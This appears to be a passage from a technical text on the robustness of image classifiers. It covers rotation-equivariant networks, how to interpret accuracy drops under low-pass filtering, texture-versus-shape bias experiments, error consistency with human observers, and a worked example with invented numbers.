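Such a network applies every filter in all four orientations. Suppose an edge detector's total responses to a picture are 5, 1, 0 and 2. Rotating the picture by a quarter turn moves these numbers one place along, to 2, 5, 1 and 0, and turns each map of responses with the picture. Later layers preserve this pattern by rotating their own filters and moving the four sets of weights one place along for each quarter turn. Summing the four responses at the end gives 8 both times, so the output is invariant to quarter turns, provided any subsampling treats all four orientations alike.

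This guarantee doesn't apply to a 30° rotation, which can produce four entirely different responses. *Invariance-inducing regularization* includes a test of a 44-layer network of this kind that also handles mirror images. For rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels, its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 16.85%, compared with 9.52% for an ordinary network. Of the four rotations the guarantee covers, only 0° is in that range, so it didn't apply to any of the nonzero rotations in the test.

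Training with random rotations raised the equivariant network's worst-case accuracy to 71.64%, with 93.08% on unaltered images. An ordinary 32-layer network trained with the same augmentation reached 58.29% and 89.93%. With the penalty for changed predictions, the ordinary network did slightly better than the equivariant one in the worst case, at 73.50%, but was almost four points less accurate on unaltered images. The equivariant design therefore seems useful even at angles its guarantee doesn't cover, although the difference in depth may account for some of the advantage.

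Rahman and colleagues add an adjustable degree of equivariance to trained networks, including ViT, DINOv2 and ResNet. They calculate how much each possible pattern of weights changes under a tiny rotation, then remove the patterns that change by more than a cutoff $b$. A low cutoff makes a layer nearly equivariant, while a high one leaves it almost unchanged. For shifts, the same procedure amounts to a blur, so it generalises Zhang's method. On ImageNet, their procedure both improved performance and reduced equivariance error.

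The method also bounds the relative error of a layer whose output should be invariant to rotation. The error is at most $\pi b$, where $b$ is the cutoff, plus a term for the error of an approximation. The bound grows with the cutoff because a pattern of weights with $k$ cycles of light and dark around the centre of the picture changes at a rate of $k$ under a tiny rotation. A cutoff of 3 keeps patterns with zero, one or two cycles and gives a bound of about 9.4. This is no restriction, since the relative error of such a layer can never exceed 2. A pattern with one cycle reaches 2 because half a turn swaps its light and dark sides. If rotations stay within 15°, or 0.26 radians, the same reasoning gives $3\times0.26\approx0.79$, so the bound is useful for slightly tilted pictures.

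## What an accuracy drop does and does not show

Suppose a low-pass filter lowers a network's accuracy from 92% to 61%. The network may have relied on a fragile cue, one that predicts the label only in images like the training images. But the filter may also have removed information that any observer needs, added harmful artifacts such as ringing, or even changed the correct label. The filtered images may also just look unlike anything in the training set. Rotations and shifts raise the same possibilities, and several can each account for part of the drop.

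| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a fragile cue | The network follows the cue even when it points to the wrong label | Transplant the cue from images of another class, and test on images from a new source |
| Lost information | People and retrained networks do worse too | Test people, and train and test a new network on altered images |
| Unfamiliar input | Equally strange alterations that leave the cue in place also lower accuracy | Add such an alteration |
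| Artefact of the procedure | The drop depends on how the software makes the alteration | Repeat with another mask, interpolation method or border |
| Changed label | People agree on a different answer | Have people label the altered images without seeing the originals |

People's answers differ from the original label both when a transformation removes information and when it changes the correct label. In the first case people guess, so their answers vary, but in the second they agree on a new label, such as 9 for an upside-down 6.

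It is harder to tell whether accuracy dropped because the network relied on a fragile cue or because the altered images were unfamiliar, since retraining on altered images restores accuracy in both cases. Luo replaced the removed frequency band with the same band from another image. One solution is to do this twice, once with a donor image from the same class and once with a donor from a different class. The two composites are about equally unnatural, so if the network does much better with same-class donors, it must be using the transplanted band as evidence about the class.

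Such a result still doesn't show that the cue is fragile. Stripes are part of a zebra's appearance, and a network that uses them will recognise zebras wherever they have stripes. Showing that a cue is fragile requires images from a new source, in which people still recognise the objects but the cue no longer predicts the label.

### From a test gap to "surface regularities"

Jo and Bengio drew a conclusion about what networks learn from their test gaps of up to 28 points. Their argument has four premises:

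1. People recognise the objects in the filtered images, so both versions of the dataset contain the same abstract concepts.
2. The two versions have different surface statistics.
3. A network that had learned the concepts would do about equally well on both versions.
4. The networks do much worse on some versions than on others.

They conclude that the networks tend to learn surface regularities in preference to abstractions.

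The only evidence for the first premise, that people can still recognise the filtered images, is a set of sample pictures. Jo and Bengio knew the premise was important, because they chose filtering over the photographic negatives used in earlier tests on the grounds that people find negatives hard to recognise. If people's accuracy fell by ten percentage points on low-pass CIFAR-10 images, a network's 18-point drop would be much less striking.

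The second premise is true because the filter deletes part of the spectrum. But a sharp mask also adds ringing (ripples near edges), which may be part of the reason the networks failed. Retraining the networks on filtered images can't settle this, because they would also adapt to the ringing. Repeating the experiment with a smooth mask, which causes less ringing, would help.

The third premise is the weakest. A network can learn both a concept and a surface cue and add up the evidence from each. Removing the cue would then lower its accuracy even though it had learned the concept. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified about 77% of low-pass images correctly, which means much of what it had learned still worked on them. High accuracy on both the original and filtered images wouldn't prove that a network had learned the concept either, because low frequencies also contain surface cues,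 such as the colour of the background.

Jo and Bengio accept this last point. They give little weight to the small gap that training on all the versions produced, and suggest that some other alteration might produce a new gap. They may be right, but this reasoning makes their hypothesis hard to refute, since a large gap counts in its favour and a small gap doesn't count against it. The problem arises because they don't define "abstraction" independently of the tests. A better definition would give networks a test they could pass, by listing in advance the kinds of image they must classify as people do, such as sketches, silhouettes and filtered photographs, none of them used in training.

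The fourth premise is well supported, with large gaps on two datasets and at two network depths.

The main hypothesis claims only a tendency, and the results support that. Jo and Bengio also take the results as evidence that networks aren't learning high-level abstractions at all, which doesn't follow from a gap in accuracy. They call it unfair to compare a network's generalisation with a person's, because people see a vast range of lighting, viewpoints and partly hidden objects. This weakens their third premise too, since a person who had seen only 50,000 sharp thumbnails might also struggle with blurred ones.

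### Texture against shape

A more specific question is whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first tested this with silhouettes and line drawings. Networks did much worse than people, but the images were also unlike any photograph in the training set, so their unfamiliarity could explain the result.

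They therefore made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. An algorithm called style transfer produced 1,280 of these from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. All four networks in the experiment had classified the source pictures correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The score, called shape bias, is

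$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. All other answers are left out. People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 22.1% and AlexNet, an older network, 42.9%.

Training on restyled images, which have the textures of random paintings, raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. The retrained network was also more robust to almost every distortion tested. The exception was low-pass filtering, which reduced its accuracy more than the ordinary network's.

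Later researchers have questioned the cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that many were hard for both people and networks to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. Participants' agreement with each other was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement.

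The score also doesn't measure how often a network recognises anything. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The score depends on the list of allowed answers as well. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks identified the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% when all 1,000 ImageNet labels were available, compared with 20% and 30% when the list was restricted. For the same networks and images, the shape's share of these averages is 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

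### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of putting cues in conflict. They criticised the earlier experiment for spreading the texture over the background and for having people answer by clicking icons that showed the objects' outlines. In their own experiment, people chose from written category names.

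The test used 800 photographs from 16 categories, and 20 people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. To suppress global shape, the experimenters cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, suppressed local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares strong edges, suppressed texture. Converting the pictures to grey removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

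| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when local shape cues were disrupted, but only a fifth when texture was weakened. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. Across all of ImageNet, local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of classes. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images, however, depended more on texture, and many trained on medical images depended on colour.

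But the two suppressions weren't equally strong. By the experimenters' measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, so comparing the accuracy drops doesn't show which cue matters more. Comparing observers under the same suppression is safer. People kept 76% of their accuracy after the finer shuffle, while the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%.

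Even that difference has more than one explanation. Shuffling creates false edges where the pieces meet, and people may be better at ignoring them. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some modern training methods, which cut out or mix parts of images, may have prepared networks for shuffled pictures. Lost information probably isn't the main cause. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet, a network that can use only small windows of an image, had the correct ImageNet label among its top five predictions 70% of the time with windows 9 pixels wide. Shuffling leaves many windows of that size intact. Training a ResNet-50 on shuffled pictures would show how much of its drop in accuracy came from unfamiliarity.

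Cue-conflict images test which cue a network follows when two disagree, while suppression tests whether it can still classify images without one. A network could call a cat with elephant skin an elephant and still recognise a cat whose fur had been smoothed away. Geirhos and colleagues also count any region with uniform statistics as texture, including a picture filled with bottles, so some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape could count as texture in the cue-conflict experiment.

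### Why high frequency isn't the same as texture

A low-pass test does not isolate texture, because frequency describes only the spacing of stripes. Texture is a repeating pattern, and it can be coarse. A zebra that fills the frame has stripes with a frequency of only a few cycles per image, and the ground-surface classifiers of Şirin and colleagues depended heavily on the very lowest frequencies. Shape also needs high frequencies wherever an outline is sharp.

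Blurring damages both texture and shape cues. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a Gaussian blur left 35% of the texture information and 66% of the shape information. Their texture score is partly circular, because half of it is the share of power above a frequency cutoff of 11, which counts high frequencies as texture by definition. In a 224-pixel picture, those frequencies include the 28 to 56 cycles that people use most to recognise objects.

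Two networks with the same shape bias can also differ in their robustness to filtering. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports a shape bias of 0.348 for both ConvNeXt-L and RegNetY, and almost the same robustness to low-pass filtering. Their relative robustness to high-pass filtering was 0.800 and 0.600.

A network's shape bias can also rise because it uses texture less, even if it uses shape no more than before. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, built a test that avoids this problem. Each pair of pictures consists of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it names both objects, so random guessing among the nine categories would succeed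 about 1% of the time.

Training on restyled images and adversarial training both raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on this score. A ViT trained on labels scored 23.6% and a SigLIP trained on captions scored 77.8%, although the two transformers have similar ImageNet accuracy. Doshi and colleagues therefore measure something that neither shape bias nor ordinary accuracy measures, though only for arrangements of fairly large pieces.

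### When blurring makes errors more human

People provide the standard for a label-preserving test, so it seems natural to prefer a classifier that behaves as they do. Wolff and colleagues measured this resemblance before and after blurring the test images for an OpenCLIP model. The main score, error consistency, is high when the model and a person are right and wrong on the same images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) explains the focus on errors: when two observers are both right on most images, the few errors say most about whether they work in the same way. The score is Cohen's kappa,

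$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},\qquad p_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance if their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$. When the accuracies are equal, kappa has a simple interpretation, which Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, derived. A kappa of 0.37 is what would result if one observer copied 37% of the other's answers and responded independently the rest of the time.

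Blurring raised error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37. It also raised the model's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96 and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. People also have a shape bias of 0.96 and an accuracy of 72%.

Suppose people are right on 72% of images and the model's accuracy falls from 78% to 72%. The agreement expected by chance then falls from 62% to 60%. With these figures, a rise in kappa from 0.28 to 0.37 means that agreement between people and the model rises only about two percentage points, from about 73% of images to about 75%. Roughly half of the rise in kappa comes from the lower chance level. This is only a rough guide because the published scores average many conditions.

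Viewing time probably explains much of the effect, because people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to take in much fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues filtered the images with a standard model of human contrast sensitivity at that duration, error consistency was 0.365, almost the same as with the best blur. With longer viewing, people would use finer detail and make fewer errors, so a different filter might match their errors best.

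When a model does better than people, higher accuracy no longer means closer resemblance to them. If the model is right on every image, its agreement with any person is what chance predicts, and kappa is zero. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible score on this benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of only 67%. Blurring is therefore useful for modeling how people see at a glance, but not for getting as many correct labels as possible.

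Small differences in error consistency mean little. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, and many published differences between networks weren't statistically significant. The gain from blurring is more credible than most because it appeared across every type of image distortion in the benchmark. Wolff and colleagues also reached 0.38 with a filter fitted directly to the benchmark, but they tested it on the same images.

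### Whether these biases predict generalisation

If reliance on high frequencies or texture were a general weakness, networks that rely on them less should do better on new kinds of images. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested this with 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. It measured each network's shape bias, its accuracy on low-pass and high-pass images relative to unfiltered ones, and the width of its critical band, the "channel" in the noise-masking experiments described earlier.

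The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on four groups of tests. A dash means that the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

| Property | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or unusually hard photographs | Drawings and restyled images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | −0.76 | −0.53 | – | 0.47 |
| Low-frequency score | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| High-frequency score | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
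| Critical band width | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 |

No property predicts accuracy in the same direction on all four groups. Networks that could use high frequencies did better on every group except adversarial images, although the usual warnings about fine detail suggest they would do worse. The correlation between the high-frequency score and adversarial accuracy was −0.40 across all the networks, but 0.53 without the adversarially trained ones.

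The high-frequency result should be interpreted with some caution. Even the best network recognised only about 9% of images from high frequencies alone. The high-pass images also had very low contrast, so the score may partly measure how well a network handles faint images. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that frequency shortcuts shared by the training and test images might explain some of the benefit.

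Wang and colleagues later searched for such shortcuts, and their results partly support this suspicion. Shortcuts helped on test images that keep the texture and hurt on those that don't. Classes with strong shortcuts also did better than others under a simple adversarial attack, which hardly changes texture.

Kim and colleagues offer another reason for the conflicting findings. On cue-conflict images, they found that higher accuracy went with a stronger texture preference among networks with the same architecture but different training, and with a stronger shape preference among networks with the same training but different architectures. They then built a test with separate shape and texture images and scored each cue by how high the correct label ranked among all the network's predictions. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, more accurate networks did better on both cues.

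That is a reasonable argument against treating shape and texture as rivals, but a more accurate network would probably rank correct labels higher on almost any recognisable picture. The shape and texture images also come from different classes, so the scores reflect both the kind of cue and the difficulty of the class. Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, so its results are weaker evidence for those expectations.

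### Reading a set of results

In an example with invented numbers, a network sorts photographs into ten kinds of vehicle, and low-pass filtering lowers its accuracy from 92% to 61%. People's accuracy falls from 96% to 92%. Almost all of their loss comes from vans and minibuses, where their accuracy drops from 94% to 76%. Their wrong answers are spread over several classes, so the filter has removed information that people need rather than turned one vehicle into another. The experimenter reports those two classes separately and continues with the other eight.

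| Test images, eight classes | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on low-pass photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 90% |
| Low-pass, sharp mask | 66% | 90% |
| Low-pass, smooth mask | 69% | 89% |
| Fine detail from another image of the same class | 86% | 89% |
| Fine detail from an image of another class | 65% | 88% |
| Ordinary, from a new website | 75% | 85% |

Filtering lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 27 points in these classes. After retraining, the drop is only 3 points, so the filtered pictures still contain nearly all the information needed to classify them. Changing the edge of the mask changes accuracy by 3 points, and leakage through the smooth mask may account for some of that, so ringing explains at most a small part of the original drop.

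Replacing an image's fine detail with detail from the same class lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 7 points, which is roughly the effect of making the picture look unnatural. Using detail from another class lowers it by 21 more. The ordinary network therefore uses fine detail to identify the class, even though the coarse content would be enough. The swap hardly affects the network trained on low-pass photographs.

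On photographs from the new website, the ordinary network lost 18 points of accuracy and the low-pass network lost 5. If people recognise these photographs as easily as the old ones, the difference suggests that the fine detail the ordinary network relied on was a fragile cue. This evidence is not conclusive, because the new photographs also differ in lighting, viewpoint and many other ways.

These results don't show that the cue is texture, since fine detail also includes the outlines of lamps and door handles. The ordinary network still gets 66% of the low-pass pictures right, so the results don't mean that it failed to learn what the vehicles look like. If most of the training pictures of each class came from one seller, compression traces would be an obvious candidate for the cue. The experimenter could test this by resaving all the original test photographs at a single JPEG setting that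 makes no visible difference, and checking whether the ordinary network loses accuracy while the low-pass network doesn't.
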